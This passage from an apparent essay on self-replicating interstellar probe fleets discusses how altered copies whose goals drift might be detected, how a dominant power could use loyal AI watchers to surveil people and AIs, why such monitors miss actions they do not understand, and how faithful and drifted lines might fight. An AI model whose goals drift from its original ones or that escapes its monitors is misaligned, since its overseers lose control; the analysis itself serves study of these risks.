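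Designers may not need selection to build a defence, and one with enough understanding of the fleet could stop a runaway line before it started. Evolution, however, tested its designs on countless animals over hundreds of millions of years. Designers could run trial fleets in their own solar system, where every machine would be only hours away by radio, and introduce altered copies on purpose. Such trials would test how well the safeguards catch known kinds of alteration, but would give much less evidence about a change in goals that takes ten thousand years of experience to appear.

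### One power or many settlers

A fleet also needs to agree on which copies have drifted. Forethought argues that an institution with uncontested military and economic power could settle such questions by force and stay in control for millions of years. It could assign a loyal AI to watch every person or AI whose loyalty it doubted. Forethought estimates that renting roughly a human brain's worth of computing power cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, each watcher would cost about $88,000 a year. If computing prices kept falling at past rates of 6-fold to 300-fold per decade, the annual cost would drop to between $290 and $15,000 in ten years.

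Forethought thinks that, in practice, the institution might only need to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, building a rival of similar strength, or leaving to settle empty parts of space. It might also have to ban any AI more capable than its own, because watchers can miss the purpose of actions they don't understand.

Efforts to prevent unauthorised settlement have to work from the start, because pursuers can never overtake an equally fast ship that left a year earlier. Forethought gives independent waves of settlers as an example of what could make global coordination permanently infeasible. Beyond about 167 light-years, even a force travelling at half the speed of light would arrive after an altered probe had launched its copies. A dominant power spread over the galaxy would therefore have to act through local guards that carry its goals, and those guards could drift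 like any other copy. If the power's own idea of happiness changed, nobody outside it would be strong enough to oppose the change.

Independent settlers avoid that single point of failure but may not agree on who has drifted. Suppose two lines of probes disagree about whether a very fast mind counts as one happy life or a thousand, even though both goal files match the original hash. Each line can accuse the other of having changed, and a vote by number of systems would favour the line that had multiplied faster. They could follow a procedure fixed before departure, such as asking unused copies of the original mind, but this would settle the dispute only if both lines still accepted the result.

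Whether faithful copies could remove altered ones by force depends on how strongly interstellar distances favour defenders. The advantage that Shulman counted on to protect faithful systems would protect altered ones too. If attackers need ten times the defender's resources, the six nearest systems on a grid couldn't remove an established altered neighbour even if they devoted everything to the attack. They would have to act while its factory was still small, when the evidence against it would also be weakest. If attackers need only equal resources, a mistaken accusation could start a war between two faithful lines.
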